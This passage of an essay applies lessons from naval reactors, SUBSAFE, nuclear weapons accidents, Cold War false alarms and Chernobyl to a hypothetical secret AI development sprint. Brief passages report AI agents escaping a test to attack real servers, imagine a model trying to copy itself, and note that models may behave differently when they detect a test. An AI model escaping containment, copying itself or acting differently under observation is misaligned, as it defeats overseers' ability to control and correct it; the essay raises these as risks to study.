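Rickover required the people who made decisions to understand the technology in detail, and he turned engineers into managers instead of hiring managers. He also insisted on what he called total responsibility, because he said that when several people share responsibility, nobody is really responsible. One person held both the Navy post and the corresponding post at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that owned the laboratories, and answered for research, construction, training, operation and repair. Holding both posts gave Rickover some independence from the officers who wanted the ships. He told Congress that its committees and the civilian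 agency had supported him fully for 30 years, and that the Navy and the Defense Department had been less consistent.

He used this independence to stop work several times and redesign or rebuild equipment, despite the cost and delay. He also refused when people pressed him to make ships lighter by reducing radiation shielding. He answered that removing 100 tons would make a typical submarine 2% lighter and expose its crew to ten times as much radiation.

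Rickover's designs were conservative from the start. He cooled the reactors with ordinary water, whose properties engineers knew well, and chose materials with a track record in similar uses. His engineers designed for the worst credible circumstances and kept systems simple enough for operators to control directly. They tested a full prototype on land before relying on the same design at sea. Rickover argued that a designer who leaves out safety margins at the beginning has to add complicated fixes later, which make the plant less reliable. Perrow worried that safety devices could do the same.

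Operators trained for a year before joining their first nuclear ship, half of it in a classroom and half on a working reactor on land. Admiral Bowman, a later head of the program, told Congress that everyone in it is expected to speak up when something seems wrong (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman, U.S. Navy*, 2003). Authority over designs stayed at the center, but anyone could raise an alarm. Carrier crews divide authority similarly. Dulac and colleagues point out that a junior sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one to go ahead. A sprint could easily copy this rule by letting every engineer pause a training run but only a few people resume it.

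Rickover also accepted outside review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, examined the safety of his ships separately from his own office. Congress also oversaw the program. In March 1970 its atomic energy committee questioned him behind closed doors and afterward published the unclassified part as *Rickover Testimony to Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. Secrecy therefore did not rule out review by people outside the program. An example of these reviewers finding a serious hazard that Rickover had missed would be stronger evidence against premise 3, that secrecy removes correction by outsiders, but his testimony contains none. A favorable letter from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2003), a federal watchdog, adds little because the board was responding mainly to reports the program had sent it.

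Rickover's program shows that urgency and secrecy do not always produce accidents. Whether an AI sprint could repeat its success depends largely on the state of the science. Rickover said that most experts in the 1940s saw nuclear propulsion as a physics problem, while he saw it as almost entirely an engineering problem. He was right, and this made conservative design possible, because an engineer can add a margin only to a quantity he knows how to calculate. AI developers do not know which quantity would have to stay below what limit for a model to remain under control, so even a leader as cautious as Rickover would not know where to add a margin.

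### K-19, Thresher and the origin of SUBSAFE

The Soviet Union was building nuclear submarines at the same time, also in secret, with reactors of the same general type. K-19 was its first nuclear submarine armed with ballistic missiles, and the government rushed it into service to catch up with the Americans. On July 4, 1961, in the North Atlantic, one of its two reactors leaked cooling water. The ship had no backup cooling system, so crew members went into the reactor compartment and welded one together, which kept the core from melting down. Eight of them died of radiation sickness within about three weeks.

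The comparison suggests that competition affects the two sides unequally, though one ship proves little about why the two navies' records differed, since the navies differed in much besides haste. The Nautilus had gone to sea more than three years before any Soviet nuclear submarine, so Rickover could stop work to rebuild equipment without falling behind, while Soviet builders thought they could not. A state that starts an AI sprint because it believes a rival is ahead would be in the Soviet position.

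The American program was not safe in every respect either. USS Thresher, the most advanced American submarine of its day, sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) describes what the Navy thinks happened. A pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding. Spray caused short circuits, the reactor shut down, and the ship lost the power to drive itself upward. Ice then probably blocked the air system that should have emptied its ballast tanks.

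Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the kind that probably failed. During the ship's last stay in the shipyard, workers used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, as many as they could check without delaying the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard. If the rest were similar, the ship had more than 400 bad joints. This is a clear case of production pressure leading to an underweighted risk, because the shipyard had good evidence of a widespread fault and the ship sailed anyway. The sinking left Rickover's safety record intact because no reactor accident occurred. The reactor may have shut down as it should have, but the ship needed its power to reach the surface.

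Less than two months later, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program to make sure submarines keep water out and can return to the surface. A submarine now needs a certificate before it can operate without restrictions, and the certificate requires signed evidence for each piece of critical work, however good the work may be. Three independent offices share control. One sets the technical rules, another manages cost and schedule, and a third audits compliance. The offices must discuss and resolve any dissent before an official signs. In annual training, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

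From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the next 40 years. It lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Better technology must explain part of the improvement, since the earlier figure includes boats from the First World War, but the drop is large enough that SUBSAFE probably explains much of it.

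Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency even in SUBSAFE after two decades of success, and people had begun to treat its requirements as goals. The Navy noticed because it had an office responsible for checking. But it built SUBSAFE only after losing a submarine and its crew. The Navy could reform after that disaster because a navy can survive the loss of a submarine. After a catastrophic accident in an AI sprint, there might be no second program to improve.

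### Doubts about the research

Roberts acknowledges that most researchers in the field choose organizations they already think are highly reliable. Even if every successful organization encourages people to report errors, researchers can't tell whether this causes the success without also studying unsuccessful organizations, which might do the same. The Berkeley group also studied units that may not resemble the larger organizations they belong to. Its examples included Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon plant and the company's management of the power grid, but Roberts lists an explosion of the company's gas pipeline in San Bruno, California, among recent failures of reliability.

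Dulac and colleagues reject the idea that these cases refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and plenty of space between planes. Aircraft carriers could delay or divert planes, and in peacetime, when the researchers visited, they could cancel flights with little harm. On this view, these organizations had good records because they had slack, which a sprint would lack. The argument is persuasive, but one piece of their evidence fits a crowded schedule better than combat. They cite the grounding of the Enterprise as a sign that combat harms reliability. The ship ran aground off San Diego, with no enemy involved, and according to Rochlin and colleagues, the cause may have been partly that the Navy had combined two exercises into one.

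Their other main objection concerns confusing reliability with safety. They illustrate it with NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed although its parts worked as intended. The landing legs produced a false signal when they unfolded. The software was designed to treat that signal as a touchdown, so it shut off the engines too early.

The habits also take a long time to form. Roberts writes that all three of the original organizations needed many years to reach the performance her team observed. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* describes a more recent hospital program, based on the same research, which reported that serious safety events had fallen to zero over nine years. The writer found zero hard to believe, and the hospital's definition of a serious safety event left room for judgment. If the improvement really took nine years, that would be too slow for a sprint, even with a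 cooperative staff and an established profession to learn from. A new organization might move faster because it has no old habits to unlearn. But Rochlin and colleagues expected the Soviet Navy, which was then fitting out a large new carrier, to need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and to lose lives along the way unless it was very lucky.

### Engineering without a specification

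Some AI developers think the field should worry less about exotic dangers and borrow more from professions that already build dangerous things safely. Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields would be enough. In 2022, he called for a specification of how AI should behave, with hundreds of pages on particular uses and acceptable error rates.

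A physicist who spent six years at an engineering firm before turning to AI safety disagrees in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* His colleagues built devices that had to work the first time, including a sensor package for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They succeeded because they knew exactly what each device had to do and in what environment, and had models that predicted its performance. They then checked the predictions against large amounts of test data to find what the models had left out.

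None of that exists for a highly capable AI, he argues. A bridge designer can write down what a bridge must do, but an AI that could found and run a company would be valuable because it did things nobody had thought of, so nobody could specify them in advance. Listing what it must not do does not solve the problem either, because a capable system could find loopholes in the rules, and nobody knows how to build one that dependably follows their spirit.

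In the comments, one reader replied that engineers could at least make AI dependable at narrow tasks. The physicist compared this to testing a car only on a dry indoor track, from which a driver would learn little about how it handles at high speed in cold rain. Another reader pointed to Nancy Leveson's methods, in which engineers specify the outcomes they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, without describing everything the system should do.

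The second reader's suggestion seems the most promising for a sprint. For SUBSAFE, the Navy chose two properties, keeping water out and getting back to the surface, and demanded evidence for those alone instead of trying to specify a good submarine. An AI program could do something similar for its network connections, passwords and shutdown procedures, and Achiam is right that ordinary engineering would help there. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly through weaknesses that any security engineer would recognize. But the comparison is limited because a model, unlike water pressure, may behave differently when it detects a test.

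The physicist calls engineering practice the least that anyone should demand of a system that must work the first time, but he doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture or time to follow it. An engineer trained in that practice would not approve a model whose behavior nobody could predict, and the leaders of a sprint would have to accept that refusal until the science had advanced enough to predict it.

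## What nuclear command and weapon safety showed

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested Perrow's theory against the more optimistic high-reliability theory, using a case that seemed bound to favor the latter. The United States had built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, flown them around the world and kept many ready to fire within minutes, all without an accidental nuclear detonation. The people in charge had strong reasons to prevent one and plenty of money to do so. The case also resembles an AI sprint more closely than aircraft carriers do, because the weapons program was secret and run by a state that feared a rival.

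Perrow, like the optimists, expects serious accidents to be rare, so the clean record could not show which theory was right. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, therefore worked out what each theory predicted about the organizations' day-to-day behavior and compared these predictions with formerly classified files. The optimists allow for people being less than perfectly rational. *The Limits of Safety*, quoted in the blog essay *High reliability organizations*, says they think good organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties".

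| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory | What Sagan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do leaders put safety first? | Yes, and everyone below them knows it | Safety competes with other goals | Commanders often put readiness for war first |
| Do backups help? | Independent backups make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | Backups add complexity and can hide failures | Backups caught some errors and created others |
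| Does military discipline help? | It teaches people to act correctly without waiting for orders | It can also teach them to protect their unit | Units sometimes concealed mistakes |
| Do organizations learn from near misses? | Yes, by trial and error | Causes are unclear, and people fear blame | They learned some lessons, often narrow ones |

### Two alarms during the Cuban missile crisis

Around midnight on October 25, 1962, while American forces were on high alert over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The figure was a bear, but the alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it gave nuclear-armed fighters the signal to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no drills during the alert and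 thought war had begun. They were starting down the runway when a man from the command post drove toward them, flashing his lights to stop them.

The fighters carried nuclear weapons for shooting down Soviet bombers. A pilot could have crashed with one aboard, or fired on an American plane he took for an enemy. Purcell (2004), in a review of *The Limits of Safety*, jokes that the bear nearly caused a nuclear strike on Cuba, but those dangers were more realistic.

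On the morning of October 28, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit the area around Tampa, Florida. The North American air defense command, NORAD, had no time to do anything but wait for an explosion, which did not come. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for a real missile. The Air Force had turned this radar toward Cuba only days earlier, as part of a hastily improvised warning system.

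Both alarms fit Perrow's theory well. Each combined two things that are harmless separately, a bear and a wiring mistake in one case and a test tape and a satellite in the other. The alert made these combinations more dangerous because it put more weapons on the runway and led people to expect an attack.

### The bomber that watched the radar

In the 1960s, a radar at Thule, Greenland, would have given the United States about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, worried that the Soviets might destroy the radar first and that nobody could tell an attack from a broken cable. So it kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby so that its crew could see whether the base was still there. Sensors on the ground would report the flash of a nuclear explosion.

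On January 21, 1968, the B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. One crew member died. The conventional explosives in all four of its hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium across the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

If the plane had hit the base, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together. If one of its bombs had also produced a nuclear explosion, the ground sensors would have detected it. Officers in the United States would then have had three apparent signs of a Soviet attack, all caused by the same crash. Sagan, who made Thule his main case on redundancy, found no evidence that the flights' planners had considered that the bomber might crash into the radar it was watching. Similar radars in Alaska and England would have shown no missiles, so war would not have followed automatically. But Fred Iklé, later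 an under secretary of defense, thought a nuclear explosion at Thule would have brought the country very close to accidental war.

The government did learn from the crash. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, it stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert the next day and kept them ready on runways instead. This improved safety by removing the hazard rather than adding another safeguard. The change came seven years after a similar crash at Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two years after one at Palomares, Spain.

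### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Early on November 9, 1979, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and in a second call the aide raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when the aide told him that other warning systems showed no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without Carter aboard.

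The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, includes this account by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. Software for simulating an attack had somehow reached the live warning display, though newspapers wrongly reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure exactly.

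The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD regularly sent SAC and the Pentagon messages giving the number of incoming missiles, normally "000". On June 3, a computer replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews ran to their planes and started the engines. NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, and the error recurred on June 6. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from that afternoon, confirms that some crews started their engines a second time.

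The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that engineers had been unable to make it fail again in tests. The Pentagon also acknowledged that the message was badly designed. The design seems to be the more important fault, because chips fail all the time and a single wrong digit could turn a report of no attack into a report of an attack.

There is a good case that the system worked. Each time, people checked the warning against sensor data and called off the response. NORAD launched no fighters in June, so it had learned something since November. Afterward, SAC was to wait for NORAD to express confidence in a warning or for data directly from the sensors. Brown expected more false alarms, but he promised Carter that these "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step.

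Sagan thinks "no chance" was much too strong. If the same alarm had come during a crisis, or while the Soviets were testing missiles, officers might have gone further. Brown's assurance also left out how the Soviets might react. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained about the November alarm, Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

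### What Sagan added to Perrow

Perrow's theory is mostly about technology. Sagan added an account of what people inside an organization want, which often differs from person to person. SAC's commanders wanted bombers that the Soviets could not destroy on the ground, and airborne alert gave them that. The policy also created a risk of crashes, but the commanders' superiors judged them mainly on other things. Under these conditions, an organization can give a risk too little weight even if nobody in it is reckless.

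Blame makes the problem worse. *On the Brink*, Sagan's review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* for The American Scholar, discusses an accident near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A 21-year-old repairman dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet and pierced a Titan II missile, and fuel began to spray out. Senior officers overruled a local commander who wanted to open the silo and let the vapor out. Two mechanics went in instead, and one of them, David Livingston, turned on a fan that made a spark. The missile exploded. Livingston died, and the nine-megaton warhead landed 200 yards away.

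The Air Force said that nobody had ordered Livingston to turn on the fan, but his partner disputed this. When an inquiry blames the lowest-ranking person involved, people have a reason to keep quiet about their next mistake, and senior officers learn nothing about their own decisions. The aircraft carrier crew that commended a sailor for reporting a lost tool gave its members a reason to report their mistakes.

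Perrow had already warned that a backup is another part that can fail. Sagan's third addition was that people also behave differently when they know a backup exists. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Several people could have checked the missiles, but each assumed that someone else had.

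Adding a second inspector can make things worse if each relies on the other to catch errors. Suppose one careful inspector misses 10% of errors. Two equally careful inspectors who work independently would miss only 1%. But if relying on each other makes each miss 40%, together they miss 16%. The pair does worse than the one careful inspector once each misses more than about 32%.

Later work on guards at nuclear facilities supports the general point. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed with Sagan that planners should not treat guards as independent backups, and argued that the same problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety task. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) used a simulation to test three of Sagan's explanations for why adding guards might make security worse: failures with a common cause, guards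 who leave the work to others, and managers who take more risks because they feel protected. The simulation supported two of the three.

### Goldsboro and the campaign for safer bombs

The engineers who designed the weapons had their own reasons to worry. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, killing three of its crew and dropping two hydrogen bombs. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, later wrote that only one switch, which stayed off during the breakup, had kept one of the bombs from exploding at full force.

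After Thule, the Pentagon required that the chance of a warhead detonating prematurely in an accident be no more than one in a million. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designed the weapons' electrical systems, burned and crushed components to see how they would fail. They found that fire could turn a circuit board from an insulator into a conductor. Fire could also melt the solder in a fuse, which was supposed to break the circuit, but the melted solder could flow back and reconnect the wires.

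In 1972 they developed a solution called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. It puts the firing circuits inside a sealed region, behind two switches known as strong links. One closes only when the crew enters a code, and the other only when the weapon moves as it would on the way to a target. Tests suggested that an accident would get past a single strong link less than once in 1,000 times. If the links fail independently, it would get past both less than once in a million:

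1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The engineers also included a weak link, a part that heat destroys early and without which the weapon cannot detonate. In a fire, this should disable the weapon before the strong links fail.

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973, read the accident reports and concluded that the country was "living on borrowed time". He required the new system in every new design. He and his superior, Glenn Fowler, also asked for older weapons to be refitted or retired, and Fowler made the request in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Peurifoy recalled that the letter caused an uproar because officials could no longer claim they had not known.

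Some Sandia managers resisted a refit because they thought it would amount to admitting that the laboratory had made mistakes, and would take money from research. They also expected new weapons to replace the old ones soon. One commission official took offense at the suggestion that the stockpile was unsafe, and Air Force officers feared that safety devices would make weapons less ready for use. From 1975 to 1990, Peurifoy's colleague Stan Spray showed burned circuit boards to more than 5,000 people, many of them senior officials. He remembered most of the people as receptive, but the money still went mainly to new weapons.

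Peurifoy worried most about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while standing on alert. In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. An expert later told senators that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl. The missile stayed on alert for almost ten years after the fire.

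The breakthrough came from outside the weapons program. In 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, listened to Peurifoy for half an hour and raised the matter with the energy secretary. The Washington Post published the safety concerns in the spring of 1990, and on June 8 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A off the alert bombers. A tribute to Peurifoy published by Nukewatch (2019) credits the thousands of briefings, two high-level reviews and a journalist's exposé, and raises the question of whether the government would act any faster if someone found a new problem.

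Drell led a panel of physicists that reviewed the stockpile for Congress that year. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), largely vindicated Peurifoy. Officials had known since 1973 how to make the stockpile safer but did not begin modifying older weapons until 1984. At the start of 1990, only 52% of the stockpile had the modern system, which the panel called relatively simple and inexpensive. The panel found no technical reason for the delay.

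The panel also found that officials had underestimated the danger. Until about 1987, designers modeled accidental explosions in two dimensions. When faster computers allowed them to use three, they found that some warheads carried a greater risk of an unintended nuclear explosion than they had believed. Officials had therefore underestimated the probability of an accident as well as overvaluing readiness, two of the errors that lead programs to underweight accident risk.

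The Navy's choice of explosive for the Trident II missile in 1983 is harder to judge. A less sensitive explosive would have been much safer in a crash or a fire, but it held only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. Using it would have meant giving up about 10% of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads, or some of each warhead's power. The Navy thought the safety gain was too small to justify this. That may have been reasonable, but the panel found that nobody had the data to know.

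Part of the problem was that the armed service that would use a weapon chaired the committees that examined its safety, and most members were officers or civilians who answered to that service. The panel wanted separate teams of critics who could take a dispute to the secretaries of defense and energy. It also wanted a weapon's supporters to have to show that it was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

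### What an unbroken record proves

The obvious reply to Sagan and Peurifoy is that the safeguards may have been good. No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, even though many have been treated terribly. *Nuclear accidents*, another essay from the same blog, quotes the writer Jim Mahaffey's count of 65 documented incidents from 1945 to 1989 in which American nuclear weapons were lost, damaged or destroyed.

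The record does support that view, but only weakly. If the chance of an accidental explosion is *p* every year, the chance of 80 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%:

(1 − 0.037)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05.

At 95% confidence, the record rules out only yearly rates above about 3.7%, or roughly one explosion every 27 years. At a rate of 1% a year, the chance of going 80 years without an explosion would still be 45%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without one.

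Counting accidents instead of years does not help much. If 65 weapon accidents produced no nuclear explosion, the chance that an accident causes one is probably below about 4.5%. The Pentagon's limit was one in a million, and confirming that from experience alone would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. The Drell panel similarly wrote that nobody could physically confirm such small risks for every contingency.

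The true rate could be far below 3.7%, and the clean record makes a rate that high much less believable. But the record barely helps anyone choose between 0.1% and 0.01%, a tenfold difference that could decide whether a weapon is worth keeping on alert. The calculation also treats every year alike, although the years when armed bombers were constantly in the air were probably more dangerous than recent ones.

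A better estimate needs other evidence, mainly from engineering and near misses. Weaver, a systems engineer at Sandia, describes how designers can claim safety levels of one in a million from the physical principles of a weapon's parts, without exploding one. Near misses are useful when we know what stopped them. A check designed for the purpose stopped the November 1979 incident, so that episode is partly evidence of safety. A man in a car stopped the one at Volk Field. At Thule, the design of the bombs probably prevented a nuclear explosion, but only luck kept the plane away from the radar.

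The list of near misses is also incomplete. An earlier historian counted 32 serious weapon accidents, about half of Mahaffey's total. A false alarm on May 28, 1980, was not public until 2012. *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, mentions an accident that its writer could not find in Sagan's book. Estimates based on the known cases therefore tend to be too low, unless the cases historians missed were mostly minor.

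### The reply from Berkeley

Todd La Porte of the Berkeley group answered Sagan in a 1994 article, "A Strawman Speaks Up". *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (Bourrier, 2011) recounts the dispute. La Porte denied that the two theories competed and presented his group's research as a continuation of Perrow's. His colleague Gene Rochlin had written in 1993 that the label "high reliability" was unfortunate because it suggested that the group measured organizations against an absolute standard. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. The group had not set out to make recommendations to other organizations.

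Perrow did not accept that the work continued his own. He also suspected that the Berkeley researchers had become too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. Perrow and Sagan relied mostly on documents written after something had gone wrong, while La Porte's group watched normal work. Such documents probably exaggerate how often things fail, while months aboard a well-run ship probably make failure seem rarer than it is.

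La Porte seems right that Sagan's findings do not refute his own. A carrier's flight deck can be very safe even if SAC's planners overlooked an obvious danger at Thule. But this defense makes high-reliability theory less useful to supporters of a sprint. If the theory describes only a few unusual organizations, the leaders of a new program cannot assume that theirs will be one of them. The American nuclear arsenal shows that money, discipline and fear of disaster are not enough to make it one.

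### What carries over to AI

The findings about organizations carry over best to an AI sprint, because they do not depend on the physics of bombs. The most worrying is how long safety fixes took. Peurifoy had a cheap solution, a senior job and the support of several official reviews, yet the government took 11 years to start modifying older weapons and about 16 to take the missile he feared most off alert. An AI sprint might last three years, so a safety engineer who met the same resistance would still be trying to persuade officials when it ended.

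The false alarms suggest another problem that AI developers already have. In 1962 and 1979, operators mistook a simulation for a real attack. In July 2026, a test spilled into the real world when OpenAI's agents left it and attacked real servers. In each case, people had relied on a boundary between testing and the outside world that was weaker than they thought.

The safety devices themselves carry over less well to AI. Engineers could multiply the failure rates of the two links because a warhead does not act on its own. That calculation does not work for agents that search for gaps, as OpenAI's did. Electric power is roughly equivalent to a weak link, since a model cannot run without it, but cutting the power to a laboratory would not stop a copy running somewhere else.

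The sprint has the advantage of more time for decisions. Carter would have had a few minutes to respond to an attack, but the program's leaders can usually delay a training run, unless they think a rival is about to overtake them.

They would also have much less experience to rely on. After three years without a catastrophe, the same calculation would rule out only yearly rates above about 63%. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but a sprint would keep replacing its models with more capable ones.

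## Secrecy and the loss of outside review

Officials kept much of the American nuclear weapons program secret, and the public learned of many of its accidents and false alarms only years later. Secrecy helped hide the weapons' designs from the Soviet Union, but it also left fewer people able to notice a danger and object. A secret AI sprint would have the same difficulty getting outside review, in which qualified people whose careers and budgets do not depend on the project examine its safety claims.

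Classification keeps information from people without a security clearance, including most scientists and journalists and nearly everyone an accident might hurt. Compartmentalization limits people who have clearances to what their jobs require, so that one spy cannot give away the whole program. Division of labor and hierarchy also keep safety information from the people with authority to act on it, even when no rule requires this and nobody hides anything. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls this structural secrecy, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster. A government can end classification or compartmentalization by changing a rule, but structural secrecy is harder to fix because everyone may assume that the information has already reached the right people.

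### Uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the bomb that physicists were designing at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Most of the workers did not know what they were making. Army officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb would need, and they assumed that smaller amounts were harmless. But a far smaller amount can sustain a chain reaction if it is dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons down and slow neutrons split uranium much more readily. The radiation could kill people nearby, although there would be no nuclear explosion.

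In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below* (1975), the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution. Segrè asked whether they would handle enriched uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then sent Feynman to inspect the plant. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had thought, because some stocks that looked acceptable within each room stood on opposite sides of the same wall. The officers were reluctant to let him explain the physics to the staff. On Oppenheimer's instructions, Feynman told them that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew how the material behaved. The officer in charge agreed after a few minutes' thought.

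Feynman was a practiced storyteller looking back 30 years, so some details may be embellished, but the mechanism is plausible. Everyone at the plant could follow the rules correctly and still create a hazard, because the people who wrote the rules did not understand the hazard either. Something similar could happen in an AI sprint if the engineers who assign passwords and network access did not know that another team had caught the model trying to copy itself during tests.

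The Oak Ridge case also counts against a simple version of premise 3, that secrecy removes correction by outsiders. Cleared physicists from another site found the danger and corrected it without telling the public anything. But they had unusual leverage, because the army could not build a bomb without Los Alamos. The program might not have listened to a reviewer who had the same clearance but whom it did not need.

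### Two warnings about Soviet reactors

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986, was an RBMK. Engineers had learned of serious faults in the RBMK's design years earlier. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), advisers to the United Nations' nuclear agency, the IAEA, revised their first account of the disaster. The publication includes a Soviet commission's report on what happened to warnings about the design.

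Boiling water cooled the reactor. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so under some conditions more steam meant more power, which made more steam. Operators controlled the power with rods that absorb neutrons. A length of graphite hung below most of the rods, and when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 meters of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite also absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could briefly raise the power there before lowering it. If operators had fully raised most of the rods, this would happen across the core at once.

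The first warning came on November 30, 1975, when an RBMK reactor at the Leningrad plant had an accident that released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. Members of a ministry commission understood that the design was at fault, and in 1976 recommended work on a faster shutdown system. But nobody told the people in charge of the RBMK plants the real causes. After the accident, new rules required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. As at Oak Ridge, the staff at Chernobyl had a safety rule without knowing the reason for it. They thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread, and they seem not to have known that too few rods could make the whole reactor unstable.

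The fate of the second warning is a better example of structural secrecy. In late 1983, startup tests at a reactor in Ignalina, Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded, showed that the rods could raise the power. The project's scientific manager called the effect extremely dangerous. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and said he would change the design, but he did not. He also recommended a limit on how many rods operators could raise fully, but the plants never adopted it. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. In the IAEA's words, "apparently the matter was forgotten." About two and a half years later, the operators of Unit 4 raised almost all the rods during a test and then triggered an emergency shutdown. The rods probably caused the final surge, although the IAEA thinks nobody may ever know for certain.

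Independent review seems to have been only part of what the Soviet reactor program lacked. The IAEA judged that such review would "surely" have brought the flaws in the Chernobyl reactor to light, but the designers already knew about them. Less than a month and a half after the explosion, officials announced the main technical fixes, including extra absorbers and a limit on how far operators could raise the rods. The country also needed a regulator that could keep the reactors shut until the flaws were corrected, and the IAEA says that no such regulator existed.

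Outsiders did more after the accident. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that violations by the operators had caused it, and they did not mention the problem with the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible and did not try to develop another. But when analysts later tried to reproduce the surge from the published figures, some had trouble matching it with steam alone and looked for an additional mechanism. The idea that the rods had contributed apparently first appeared in Western studies, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. The outside experts in Vienna had missed it because they all relied on the same incomplete account, but analysts with no access to the reactor's designers worked it out once they could test that account themselves.

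### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to heat the nitrogen around it, the reaction might spread across the planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who led that part of the project. Hans Bethe checked Teller's figures and soon concluded that they left out important heat losses. Physicists went over the question again before the first test on July 16, 1945.

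The best-known calculation is in the Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of very hot air with the energy that the region would lose as radiation:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained.

The reaction could spread only if the safety factor fell below 1. Konopinski and his coauthors deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses much more readily than they had reason to expect. Even so, the lowest safety factor was about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees, about a thousand times hotter than a fission bomb. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

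"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (LA-602) is dated August 1946, by which time five atomic bombs had exploded. Physicists had concluded from earlier calculations that the first test would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. But everyone who checked the question worked on the Manhattan Project, and the report stayed secret until the 1970s.

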